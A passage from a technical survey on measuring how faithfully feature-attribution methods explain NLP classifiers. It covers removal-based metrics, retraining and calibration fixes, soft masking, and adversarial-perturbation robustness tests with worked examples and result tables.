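On SNLI, random search found sets of words that, on their own, made the ordinary classifier slightly more confident than the full text did, as "did" does in the Tesla question. After retraining, even the best sets it found left the classifier 15.4 points less confident than the full text did. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make the metrics easier to exploit, because more sets of words push confidence to nearly 0 or 1. This probably explains part of the change. But a classifier trained on incomplete text may also have learned to use whatever evidence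 is left, which should lower its comprehensiveness even for a perfectly faithful explanation.

An earlier approach retrains the classifier after the removal. Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR (remove and retrain) for images, replacing the top-ranked pixels with an uninformative value such as grey. The text version masks the top-ranked words throughout the dataset, trains a new model on the masked text, and checks whether it performs worse than a model trained after random masking. If the text is redundant, even a faithful explanation may appear to fail this test. For example, masking "great" in "The movie is great. I really liked it." leaves enough evidence for the new model to learn the sentiment.

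*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) fixed this by recomputing the explanation after each round of masking and retraining, so that "liked" can rank first once "great" is masked. The scores below are 0 when an explanation does no better than random masking, and 100 when performance immediately falls to the level it has with every word masked.

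| Dataset and explanation | BiLSTM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, gradient norm | 18.7 | 50.7 |
| SNLI, Integrated Gradients | -13.9 | 56.7 |
| SST-2, gradient norm | 7.6 | 26.1 |
| SST-2, Integrated Gradients | 37.8 | 32.9 |

On SNLI, Integrated Gradients was the worst of the four methods tested with the BiLSTM and the best of three with RoBERTa, so a method's result on one classifier is weak evidence of how it will do on another. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge three drawbacks of the procedure. It needs many training runs, and it evaluates a method on a type of network, not on the particular classifier somebody wants explained. It can also leak the answer. If the explanations cause "bad" to be removed from negative reviews only, any "bad" that remains becomes a sign of a positive review. They argue that this leak can make an explanation look less faithful than it is, but never more.

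Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid repeated retraining by training the classifier once to handle masked text. They leave half of each training batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens, between 0% and 100%, in the other half. They trained RoBERTa this way on 16 datasets and found no loss of performance on complete text. To test whether masked inputs were unfamiliar to the classifier, they compared its internal activations on masked test texts with those on masked validation texts. Only classifiers trained with masks consistently showed no sign of unfamiliar input, though this statistical test can't prove that the inputs are familiar.

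With this classifier, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar masked words in order of importance and measured how far performance fell below its level under random masking. The average gap on SST-2 was 51.6 points for signed leave-one-out, 31.8 for signed Integrated Gradients and 12.2 for the gradient norm. They expected leave-one-out to do well because it also masks words. So the choice of replacement can still favour a method that uses the same replacement, even when the classifier is familiar with masked text. Keeping the sign of the importance scores mattered at least as much, since unsigned leave-one-out scored only 16.6.

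Mask-aware training seems to be the best of these solutions for someone about to train a classifier. It doesn't help with a classifier already in use, because a retrained version may reach its decisions differently.

### Correcting the outputs of a finished classifier

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) leave the classifier unchanged and adjust its outputs to correct for missingness bias, the tendency of a classifier to drift towards certain classes when parts of the input are missing. In one of their examples, an image classifier correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, but classifies the scan as healthy after they cover irrelevant parts of the image and leave the tumour visible.

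They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class $c$ on incomplete inputs, $r_c$, and on complete ones, $s_c$:

$$\text{missingness bias} = \sum_c r_c \ln\frac{r_c}{s_c}$$

If a classifier labels half of all complete reviews positive, but 90% of them once words are missing, the bias is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. A bias of zero means that the overall class frequencies haven't changed. This is a fairly weak guarantee because errors in opposite directions cancel out. For example, the bias would still be zero if removing words turned half the positive predictions negative and the same number of negative predictions positive.

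Their correction, MCal, replaces the classifier's raw class scores $z$ with $Wz + b$. They choose the matrix $W$ and vector $b$ so that predictions on incomplete inputs match the classifier's predictions on the complete ones as closely as possible. With two classes, this means fitting only six numbers. Any local optimum of the fitting problem is also a global one, so standard training methods will find the best correction of this form. Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction of input missing.

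They tested MCal on medical images, tables of patient data, and medical exam questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B. It often reduced the bias more than retraining did, without harming accuracy, and they conclude that the bias is often superficial. The evidence that LIME and SHAP explanations also improve comes from the brain scans, where their top-ranked features had better sufficiency. Some of that improvement may be automatic, because MCal is designed to recover the original prediction from incomplete input, which is what sufficiency measures. MCal also uses only the class scores, so it makes the same correction to two damaged texts with the same scores, even if one got those scores because it lost its evidence and the other because it looks odd.

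### Erasing part of every word

Another option is to make the damage less abrupt. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, erase part of each word's embedding, in proportion to the word's importance score. If $e_i$ is the embedding of word $i$ and $a_i$ is its score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the damaged embedding is

$$e'_i = e_i \odot m_i, \qquad m_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

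Each entry of $m_i$ is 1 with probability $q_i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\odot$ multiplies $m_i$ and the embedding entry by entry, so a random subset of the embedding's entries becomes zero. Soft comprehensiveness sets $q_i = 1 - a_i$, so important words lose the most entries, while soft sufficiency sets $q_i = a_i$, so they keep the most.

Take the phrase "truly dull film", with invented scores and embeddings of four numbers each. The last two columns show one possible random draw.

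| Word | Score | Embedding | Soft comprehensiveness | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truly | 0.50 | 0.2, -0.5, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.2, 0, 0, 0.1 | 0, -0.5, 0.7, 0 |
| dull | 0.75 | -0.9, 0.4, 0.3, -0.6 | 0, 0, 0.3, 0 | -0.9, 0.4, 0, -0.6 |
| film | 0.25 | 0.1, 0.6, -0.2, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.6, 0, 0.8 | 0, 0, 0, 0.8 |

Zhao and Aletras then compare the loss of confidence with the loss from erasing everything. If $p$ is the original confidence, $p'$ the confidence after the damage and $p_0$ the confidence when every embedding is zero, and if $p$ is greater than $p_0$, their formulas reduce to

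$$\text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{\max(0,\, p - p')}{p - p_0}, \qquad \text{soft sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{\max(0,\, p - p')}{p - p_0}$$

Each formula uses the $p'$ from its own damaged text, and a higher score is better on both. Suppose the classifier is 95% confident that the phrase is negative, and 50% confident when every embedding is zero. A confidence of 65% in the comprehensiveness column gives a score of 0.30/0.45, or 0.67. A confidence of 86% in the sufficiency column gives a score of 1 - 0.09/0.45, or 0.80.

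Unlike the ordinary scores, these take into account every word and the differences in importance between words, and they don't require choosing how many words to remove. To check whether they work better, Zhao and Aletras paired real explanations with random ones for the same texts and counted how often the real one scored higher, a measure called diagnosticity. They used five explanation methods, with classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and SciBERT, a version of BERT for scientific text. "Hard" in the table means removing whole words.

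| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, hard | Comprehensiveness, soft | Sufficiency, hard | Sufficiency, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.409 | 0.431 | 0.384 | 0.467 |
| AG News | 0.416 | 0.649 | 0.385 | 0.294 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 0.315 | 0.628 | 0.344 | 0.560 |
| MultiRC | 0.434 | 0.406 | 0.282 | 0.527 |
| Average | 0.394 | 0.529 | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The averages rise, but the gains are uneven, and in two cases the soft score does worse. Most of the figures are below one half, which seems worse than chance. Ties are one possible reason. The formulas treat any rise in confidence as no change, so if confidence rises whichever set of words is removed, both explanations get a comprehensiveness of zero and tie, and the count includes only outright wins. With 35 wins, 30 losses and 35 ties in 100 pairs, the result would be 0.35 even though the real explanation won more often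 than it lost.

Real explanations may also score lower than random ones. For one medical abstract, the top fifth of DeepLIFT's ranking repeated a few words, such as the drug name "aliskiren" and "in", while the random selection was more varied. Hard comprehensiveness was 0.813 for DeepLIFT and 0.853 for the random list. Zhao and Aletras suggest that such repetition sometimes lets random lists capture more information. The averages don't show how much of the shortfall comes from explanations that score the same as random lists and how much from those that score lower.

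Soft masking may also favour methods that use a baseline of zeros, since it fills embeddings with zeros. DeepLIFT, which uses one, went from second-lowest of the five methods on hard comprehensiveness (0.372) to highest on the soft version (0.561). But Integrated Gradients has the same baseline and went from first to fourth, so the evidence is mixed.

### Making explanations erase the same amount

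Researchers soon used the soft scores alongside the hard ones. In *When Explainability Meets Privacy*, for example, Dhaini, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) averaged both into a single measure of explanation quality for BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa classifiers.

The soft scores have a flaw. In the extreme case, an explanation that gives every word a score of 1 gets perfect marks on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, even though it doesn't distinguish between any two words. The comprehensiveness test removes every word, so $p' = p_0$ and the score is 1. The sufficiency test keeps every word, so $p' = p$ and the score is again 1.

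*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, January 2026) showed that milder forms of this problem affect real comparisons. It used a version of the soft scores for large language models that randomly keeps or erases whole word embeddings and measures the shift in the model's next-word probabilities. In both this version and the original, the share of the text kept in the sufficiency test depends on the average importance score. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on IMDb film reviews. Value Zeroing scores a word by erasing its internal representation, and Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention.

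| Explanation | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every established method here, probably because they kept at least four times as many words as most of those methods did.

Huang and Chan's solution is to raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each explanation so that the average reaches a fixed target $\pi$:

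$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Raising the scores to the power $\alpha$ keeps their ranking the same. For "truly dull film", the scores 0.50, 0.75 and 0.25 average 0.50. A second method might produce their squares, 0.25, 0.56 and 0.06, which average 0.29. With a target of 0.50, $\alpha$ is 0.5 for the second method, which turns its scores back into the first method's, so both explanations get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

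After this adjustment, random scores had the worst sufficiency on IMDb with both models tested, Llama and Mistral. This is strong evidence that the earlier result came from the amount of text kept. No method was clearly best on sufficiency. Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness with both models, but its lead with one was only 0.003.

Comprehensiveness remained a problem because random scores ranked first of nine methods on SST-2 with one model and second with the other. Most methods beat random scores only when the target was above one half, and Huang and Chan can't say whether the models needed more context or the explanations put their top words in the wrong order. They also accept that text with erased embeddings may still differ from natural text. Yin and colleagues had tried to reduce this problem by adding small amounts of noise to the important words instead of erasing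 them.

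## Measuring the minimum adversarial perturbation of the important words

A tester can add noise to the embeddings of the important words, instead of erasing the words, and look for the smallest amount of noise that flips the label. If the classifier relies on those words, a little noise should be enough. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) proposed this test in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* and tried it on image classifiers and on a BiLSTM that sorts questions from Yahoo! Answers into ten topics. Yin and colleagues then adapted it to the usual text datasets and to BERT.

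Hsieh and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing a replacement for removed features, because any choice makes some features look unimportant. For example, if the tester replaces removed pixels with black, removing a dark-coloured dog barely changes the picture, so the dog seems unimportant even if the classifier relied on it heavily. Adding noise to a feature's actual value avoids the need for a replacement.

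### Two assumptions and two scores

The test rests on two assumptions, which Hsieh and colleagues call intuitive and do not try to prove:

1. When the important features stay fixed, changes to the other features have a weaker influence on the prediction.
2. When only the important features may change, even a small change can easily flip the prediction.

Let $e$ be the embeddings of a text, $f(e)$ the class that the classifier predicts and $y$ its original prediction. For a set of words $S$, the minimum adversarial perturbation is

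$$\epsilon^*_S = \min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(e+\delta)\neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \delta_i = 0 \text{ for every word } i \text{ outside } S$$

$\delta$ contains one number for each number in the embeddings, and $\|\delta\|$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the noise moves one word's embedding by 0.5 and another's by 1.2, then $\|\delta\| = \sqrt{0.25 + 1.44} = 1.3$. With 100 numbers per embedding, the attacker can change 200 numbers when the relevant set has two words.

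Hsieh and colleagues call this quantity Robustness-S and use it twice. They first perturb the relevant set, where a lower value is better because of assumption 2. They then perturb all the other words, where a higher value is better because of assumption 1. The two scores are related in the same way as comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Yin and colleagues use only the first score, from perturbing the relevant set, and call it sensitivity.

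Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) had already proposed the second score for image classifiers in *c-Eval*. They warn that it should only be used to compare explanations of similar size, since listing many unnecessary features can raise an explanation's score. The same applies to the first score, because adding a word to $S$ can never increase $\epsilon^*_S$. The attacker can leave the extra word unchanged.

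*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) gives some formal support for the assumptions. For inputs with discrete features, it calls a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction when held fixed. It proves that a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal adversarial example, which is a set of changes that flips the prediction only if all of them are made. This links adversarial examples to relevance but doesn't rank the relevant features. The result also concerns the number of features changed, not the amount of noise, so it doesn't show whether the most important words need the least noise.

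An explanation also scores better on this test for including words that oppose the prediction, such as "hate" in the earlier example. Hsieh and colleagues consider this an advantage. They also define a targeted version, in which the noise must change the prediction to one particular class. For a question that the classifier labelled "sport", the targeted score can show which words keep it from being labelled "health". With two classes, the targeted and ordinary versions are the same.

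Removing words is a special case of perturbing them. Setting the embeddings of $S$ to zero amounts to adding noise of size $\|e_S\|$, where $e_S$ contains those embeddings. If this flips the label, then $\epsilon^*_S$ is at most $\|e_S\|$. But a tiny amount of noise in the right direction can flip the label even when removing the same words completely does not.

### Finding the smallest noise

Both groups search for the noise with projected gradient descent (PGD), the gradient attack described earlier. They ignore the gradient for words outside $S$, so that only the chosen words change, and shrink the noise back to size $\epsilon$ whenever a step takes it past that limit. The attack starts with no noise and can stop as soon as the label flips. Each round replaces $\delta$ with

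$$\Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta - \alpha\, M_S \nabla s(e+\delta)\big)$$

where $s$ is the score of the predicted class, $\alpha$ is the step size, $M_S$ sets the entries for words outside $S$ to zero, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ does the shrinking. Hsieh and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both use 100 steps and a step size of 1.0.

One run only shows whether the attack succeeds within one limit. To find the smallest limit that works, the tester uses binary search, which halves the remaining range each time. Here is an invented example that starts with a range of 0 to 8:

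| Limit tried | Did the label flip? | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | yes | 0 to 4 |
| 2 | no | 2 to 4 |
| 3 | yes | 2 to 3 |
| 2.5 | no | 2.5 to 3 |
| 2.75 | yes | 2.5 to 2.75 |

The tester then repeats the search for relevant sets of different sizes. Yin and colleagues use the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the tokens. They plot the noise against the size of the set and report the area under the curve, which Hsieh and colleagues compute by joining neighbouring points with straight lines:

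$$\text{AUC} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{y_i + y_{i-1}}{2}\,(x_i - x_{i-1})$$

Suppose the five sets need noise of 3.0, 2.2, 1.8, 1.6 and 1.5. The averages of neighbouring values are 2.6, 2.0, 1.7 and 1.55, which add up to 7.85. Each interval is 0.1 wide, so the AUC is 0.785. If the horizontal axis showed percentages instead of fractions, the AUC would be 78.5. AUCs from different studies may therefore not be on the same scale.

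This test takes much more computation than the averaged version of comprehensiveness, which needs six runs of the classifier and no gradients. With ten halvings for each of five set sizes, testing one explanation of one text can take 5,000 gradient computations.

### Why an attack only gives an upper bound

A successful attack proves that noise of that size is enough to flip the label, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the noise is too small, since a better attack might have succeeded. After the attack fails at 2.5, the binary search in the example rules out all smaller noise, but the true minimum could be 1.9. The reported score is therefore an upper bound on $\epsilon^*_S$.

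A weak attack overestimates the minimum perturbation. This makes an explanation score worse than it should when the tester perturbs the important words, and better than it should when the tester perturbs the other words.

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) measured how far an attack's result was from the true minimum perturbation, using a network small enough to analyse exactly. The network recognised handwritten digits and had three layers of 24 neurons each. They first ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the size of the noise directly, and then used a verification program called Reluplex to find the true minimum. Where Reluplex finished and noise was measured by its largest change to any pixel, the attack came within about 12% of the minimum on average. In many cases, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the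 attack's best result.

They attribute this to local minima. Gradient descent sometimes first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and settled on a more distant one. Starting from random nearby points did not help much.

Errors of this size could reverse a comparison. Suppose explanation A has a true minimum of 1.0 and explanation B has 1.2, so A is better. If the attack overestimates A by 40% and B by 12%, the measured values are 1.40 for A and 1.34 for B. Averaging over many texts reduces the effect of these errors, but only if the attack doesn't consistently overestimate more for one kind of relevant set.

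Vu and colleagues give an example in which the order stayed the same despite a large change in the attack. They compared a LIME explanation of a photograph of a dog with a plain square of the same size in the middle of the photograph. The table shows how much noise was needed when the attack had to leave either the LIME region or the square unchanged, so higher is better.

| Attack | LIME explanation | Central square |
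|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.630 | 0.615 |
| Gradient, many steps | 0.980 | 0.970 |
| Gradient, one step | 1.312 | 1.296 |

LIME does best every time, but only by 1% or 2%, while switching attacks doubles the score. We therefore can't compare scores across studies unless they used the same attack. Across 30 explanations, the scores from the three attacks were strongly correlated, which gives some support to comparisons made with one attack.

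The result may depend on the implementation of an attack as well as the choice of attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on image classifiers and scored each by how close it came to the smallest perturbations that any of them found. One variant of PGD scored 90.9% with its original code and 26% in a popular software library. The library's version restarted from five random points by default instead of one, and used up its budget before trying smaller perturbations.

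Hsieh and colleagues used a fixed step size, as did Yin and colleagues, but none of the top-ranked attacks did. Hsieh and colleagues say they chose their settings because these gave the tightest bounds most efficiently, but a better attack could probably lower some of their scores. No attack that Cinà and colleagues tested was best on every input, so the safest approach is to run several and keep the smallest perturbation found for each relevant set.

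Gradient attacks can also fail because of gradient masking, where a network's gradients are close to zero or misleading even though adversarial examples exist nearby. A very confident classifier can cause a mild form of this problem. When the probability of "positive" is 99.99%, small changes to the embeddings hardly affect it, so its gradient is tiny. The raw class scores, which the network converts to probabilities, usually provide a more useful gradient. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) presents an attack that searches directly for the nearest adversarial example and, according to the paper, resists gradient masking better than PGD.

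### Why exact verification does not scale

Verification programs prove that no noise below a certain size can flip the label, which gives a lower bound on $\epsilon^*_S$. Combined with the upper bound from an attack, this makes some comparisons certain. If an attack flips the label with noise of 1.0 on explanation A's words, and a verifier proves that explanation B's words need at least 1.1, then A has the better score.

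The exact minimum is hard to compute. Finding it is an NP-complete problem for the standard networks that Reluplex handles, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Even for their tiny digit classifier, Carlini and colleagues got exact answers in only 38 of 90 cases when they measured noise by its largest change to any pixel, and in only 6 when they measured it by the sum of all changes.

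Methods that need less computation find only a lower bound, which may be far below the true minimum. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) computed such bounds for noise on one or two words, which is equivalent to testing a relevant set of that size. The bounds were averaged over ten sentences of at most 32 tokens for one word and at most 16 tokens for two. The paper describes the gap between its lower and upper bounds as reasonable compared with earlier work on simpler networks, where the upper bounds were about ten times the lower ones. With a gap that wide, the bounds would settle a comparison between two explanations only if one explanation's words needed more than ten times as much noise as the other's.

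Hsieh and colleagues decided against verification because it was too slow and its bounds were too loose. Yin and colleagues used verification to build an explanation method for their BiLSTM but could not run the method on BERT.

This was still far from practical in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes competition problems whose vision transformers have two or three layers, compared with 12 in the standard version of BERT. Their designers also simplified the architecture to make verification easier. The competition's text problems leave out the language model. A separate model turns each sentence into a vector, and the verifier analyses only a two-layer network that classifies vectors of 30 numbers.

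Another set of problems uses image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. The winning program still failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 test cases within 1,000 seconds each. The competition also includes problems with hidden adversarial examples that PGD has trouble finding, to catch verifiers that wrongly declare a network safe. For now, scoring explanations of a BERT-sized classifier requires attacks.

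### The linear case

For a linear classifier we can work out the minimum by hand, which shows what the test rewards. Suppose the classifier has two classes and predicts $y$ whenever the margin

$$m = w\cdot e + b$$

is positive. The vector $w$ is the gradient of the margin, and $w_S$ is the block of $w$ that belongs to the words in $S$. Adding noise $\delta$ to those words changes the margin to $m + w_S\cdot\delta$. To reach the decision boundary, the noise has to satisfy

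$$w_S\cdot\delta = -m$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|w_S\cdot\delta|$ is at most $\|w_S\|\,\|\delta\|$. The noise must therefore have a size of at least $m/\|w_S\|$. It reaches the boundary with exactly that size when it points directly against $w_S$, so

$$\epsilon^*_S = \frac{m}{\|w_S\|}$$

The words' embeddings enter this formula only through $m$, which is the same for every choice of $S$. In contrast, removing word $i$ by setting its embedding to zero lowers the margin by $w_i\cdot e_i$, the word's contribution to the prediction.

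Take a three-word text with $m = 2$ and $b = 0$:

| Word | Gradient norm | Noise needed | Contribution | Margin after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| second | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| third | 0.5 | 4 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

The noise test ranks the first word highest because that word needs the least noise to flip the label. Removal ranks the second word highest and the first word lowest.

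The first word can have a large gradient and a small contribution because its embedding is almost perpendicular to the gradient. If all three embeddings have a length of 2, the cosine of the angle between embedding and gradient is 0.05 for the first word and 0.75 for the second. The first word is nearly neutral, but a small change to its embedding in the right direction would make it strong evidence for the other class.

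The disagreement gets worse for pairs of words. The gradient norm of a pair is the square root of the sum of the two words' squared norms, so the first and second words together have a norm of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24.

| Pair | Noise needed | Margin after removal |
|---|---|---|
| first and second | 0.89 | 0.3 |
| first and third | 0.97 | 1.5 |
| second and third | 1.79 | 0.2 |

The best pair for the removal test, the second and third words, is the worst for the noise test.

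Both tests are valid, but they measure different things. The noise test rewards local sensitivity, meaning how fast the output would change if a word's embedding moved. The removal test rewards contribution, meaning how much of the present output comes from the word. A developer needs the contributions to learn what produced a decision and the sensitivities to learn where it is fragile. On a linear classifier, ranking words by gradient norm gives the best possible score on the noise test for every size of relevant set, while gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros, recover the contributions exactly and do best on removal.

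The noise test can't distinguish between explanations of the same size when a classifier averages the embeddings of all the words and applies a linear function to the average. Every word then has the same gradient, so the noise needed to change the prediction depends only on how many words are in the relevant set. An explanation of a negative review that picks out "terrible" scores the same as one that picks out "the", although removing the words would distinguish them.

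The two scores that Hsieh and colleagues proposed also turn out to be closely linked here. The squares of the gradient norms for the relevant set and for the rest add up to the square for the whole text. Dividing by $m^2$ gives an identity that Vu and colleagues derived geometrically:

$$\frac{1}{(\epsilon^*_{\text{all}})^2} = \frac{1}{(\epsilon^*_{S})^2} + \frac{1}{(\epsilon^*_{\text{rest}})^2}$$

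The left side of the identity is fixed for a given text, so a lower value for the relevant set always means a higher value for the rest, and the second score adds no information. Vu and colleagues checked the identity on example images with three large image classifiers and found that it nearly held. BERT may behave differently, since words interact more in a transformer than in any linear model. But a network is often close to linear over short distances, and the noise test is designed to find short distances.

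The result also depends on how the tester measures noise. If we use the largest change to any single number instead of the usual Euclidean distance, the minimum becomes $m$ divided by the sum of the absolute values in $w_S$. This can change which word needs less noise. With Euclidean distance, a word whose gradient is (2, 0, 0, 0) needs less than one whose gradient is (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9), because its gradient has a norm of 2 rather than 1.8. With the largest change, the second word needs less, because the absolute values in its gradient sum to 3.6 rather than 2. Vu and colleagues found no research on which distance suits explanations best and chose Euclidean distance partly because efficient attacks existed for it.

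### Whether noise escapes the unnatural-input problem

Yin and colleagues argue that small noise preserves the structure of a sentence and the interactions between its words, whereas removing words destroys them. They tested this with a dependency parser, a program that works out which word each word in a sentence depends on. In "I saw a cat with a telescope", for example, it must attach "with" to either "saw" or "cat". They compared the parser's full output before and after each test on 100 sentences with this kind of ambiguity.

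| Explanation | Similarity after removal | Similarity after noise |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-based | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Gradient times input | 0.79 | 0.95 |

The noise clearly did less damage to the rest of the sentence than removal did. Part of this advantage comes from the test's design, because the search is for the smallest noise that changes one decision, while removal erases the chosen words completely.

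But noisy embeddings don't correspond to any sentence a person could write. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, to its nearest neighbour. Distance here means the largest difference between two embeddings in any single coordinate. The closest pair of tokens was 0.030 apart and the median distance was 0.106, while the noise in that study was 0.001 to 0.002. Noise that small never changes one token's embedding into another's. If it flips a prediction, we learn something about the network's behaviour near the text, but not about any text that a user could enter.

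The objection that Hase and colleagues raised against mask tokens also applies here, because training never determined how the classifier should respond to points between real tokens. Being close to a real sentence helps less than it would if the noise were random, because the attack searches for the direction in which the classifier's output changes fastest, and that may be where training left its behaviour most arbitrary.

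Hsieh and colleagues recognise a related danger in removal tests. When SHAP did surprisingly well on one such test with photographs, they suspected that it had found "adversarial artifacts", features that are easy to attack but have no clear meaning. Their own test is designed to find such features. They argue that the regions most open to attack may still be meaningful, and show examples where these regions cover the object in the photograph. This is a fair defence for those pictures, but it judges the explanation by whether it looks sensible to people, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

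The noise test avoids gaps and broken grammar, but its inputs are still unlike anything in the training data. This doesn't matter if we use the score only to describe the function the network computes near one text. But it weakens the score as evidence of how the classifier uses words, just as it does when we remove words, though probably less so when the noise is small.

A tester can keep the text real by counting word swaps instead of measuring noise. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) did this across whole texts, not just among an explanation's top words. Only about 6% of BERT's predictions on SNLI were guaranteed not to change under any four substitutions from the permitted list. On long film reviews, 62% were guaranteed not to change under any three, and the paper reports no figure for four because checking took too long. A tester could allow swaps only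 within the relevant set, but the score would be coarse, and many explanations would tie if most predictions on short texts flip after one to four swaps.

The text problems in the 2026 verification competition suggest a compromise. They define the permitted noise around each sentence as the smallest box that contains the embeddings of its generated paraphrases, and the verifier checks every point in that box. The box is therefore based on changes that real writers might make, although most points in it don't correspond to any sentence. The method can't yet show which words matter, because each embedding represents a whole sentence.

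## How explanation methods score on the minimum adversarial perturbation

On a linear classifier, no ranking scores better than the gradient norm on the noise test, while methods that measure contributions do best when words are removed. Two groups have measured the minimum adversarial perturbation for a range of explanation methods on neural text classifiers. Their results match the pattern for linear classifiers closely on BiLSTM but only partly on BERT.

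### Question topics on Yahoo! Answers

Hsieh and colleagues used 100 questions from Yahoo! Answers and a BiLSTM that classifies 71% of test questions correctly. They took the five words that each method ranked highest and measured the noise needed when only those words could change, and again when only the other words could. The figures are areas under the curve.

| Explanation | Noise on top words (lower is better) | Noise on other words (higher is better) |
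|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 2.41 | 2.13 |
| Gradient | 2.91 | 1.97 |
| Counterfactual | 2.96 | 1.95 |
| Expected gradients | 2.99 | 1.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.14 | 1.86 |
| SHAP | 3.34 | 1.81 |
| Leave-one-out | 4.04 | 1.74 |
| Random | 7.64 | 1.71 |

The counterfactual method searches for a small change to a few features that alters the prediction. Expected gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines. Greedy-AS is Hsieh and colleagues' own method.

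Every method does far better than random on the first score. The second score ranks the methods in almost the same order, except that the counterfactual method and expected gradients swap places. The linear identity in the previous section predicts this, so the second column adds very little here.

Hsieh and colleagues found it interesting that the plain gradient did so well, because researchers usually treat it as a weak baseline. They conjecture that it benefits from needing no reference value, whereas leave-one-out replaces words with zeros. The linear case suggests a more direct reason, that the gradient measures what this test scores. If so, leave-one-out would still score worse than the gradient even with a perfect replacement for the missing word.

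Greedy-AS builds an explanation by running the test itself. It starts with an empty relevant set and repeats four steps:

1. Draw 5,000 random groups of words from those it hasn't chosen yet.
2. Add each group to the chosen words, and use PGD to estimate the noise needed for the combined set.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts this noise from which words are in the group.
4. Move the words with the lowest coefficients into the relevant set.

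This resembles LIME, except that LIME's regression predicts the classifier's probability. Hsieh and colleagues use groups because two words can look irrelevant separately and still matter together. On handwritten digits, adding the best single pixels one after another scored 171.56, not much better than the random score of 193.75. Greedy-AS scored 82.81, and a single regression without repetition scored 83.59, so nearly all the gain on this score came from testing features in groups. The method takes 136 seconds for one large photograph, compared with 0.024 seconds for the gradient.

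On the Yahoo! questions, Greedy-AS needed 17% less noise than the gradient. Hsieh and colleagues report significance tests only for their two image datasets, and Greedy-AS's lead over the gradient was not significant on photographs.

### BERT and BiLSTM on the usual datasets

Yin and colleagues tested 200 texts from each of SST-2, Yelp and AG News, and averaged their results over three training runs. They added three explanation methods adapted from research on adversarial attacks.

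VaPGD runs the PGD attack on all the words at once, for 50 steps within a neighbourhood of fixed size. The attack doesn't have to flip the prediction. VaPGD then scores each word by how far its embedding moved, $\|e_i^{(50)} - e_i\|$. PGDInp uses the same attack but multiplies the movement by the embedding, $(e_i - e_i^{(50)})\cdot e_i$. With one step instead of 50, VaPGD would give the same ranking as the gradient norm, and PGDInp the same ranking as gradient times input. The extra steps let the attack adjust to changes in the gradient as the embeddings move.

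Certify uses a verification program to find two linear functions that bound the classifier's output from above and below at every point within a certain distance of the text. A word's score is the dot product of its embedding and its coefficients in one of these functions. Yin and colleagues could run Certify only on the BiLSTM.

The table gives their results for SST-2. Higher comprehensiveness and lower noise are better. The two classifiers use different embeddings, so their noise figures are not comparable.

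| Explanation | BERT, comprehensiveness | BERT, noise | BiLSTM, comprehensiveness | BiLSTM, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.562 | 0.626 | 0.609 | 4.367 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.498 | 0.655 | 0.595 | 4.436 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.420 | 0.711 | 0.606 | 4.500 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.266 | 0.820 | 0.538 | 4.404 |
| Gradient times input | 0.257 | 0.814 | 0.520 | 4.327 |
| Certify | not tested | not tested | 0.524 | 4.317 |
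| PGDInp | 0.390 | 0.560 | 0.548 | 4.228 |
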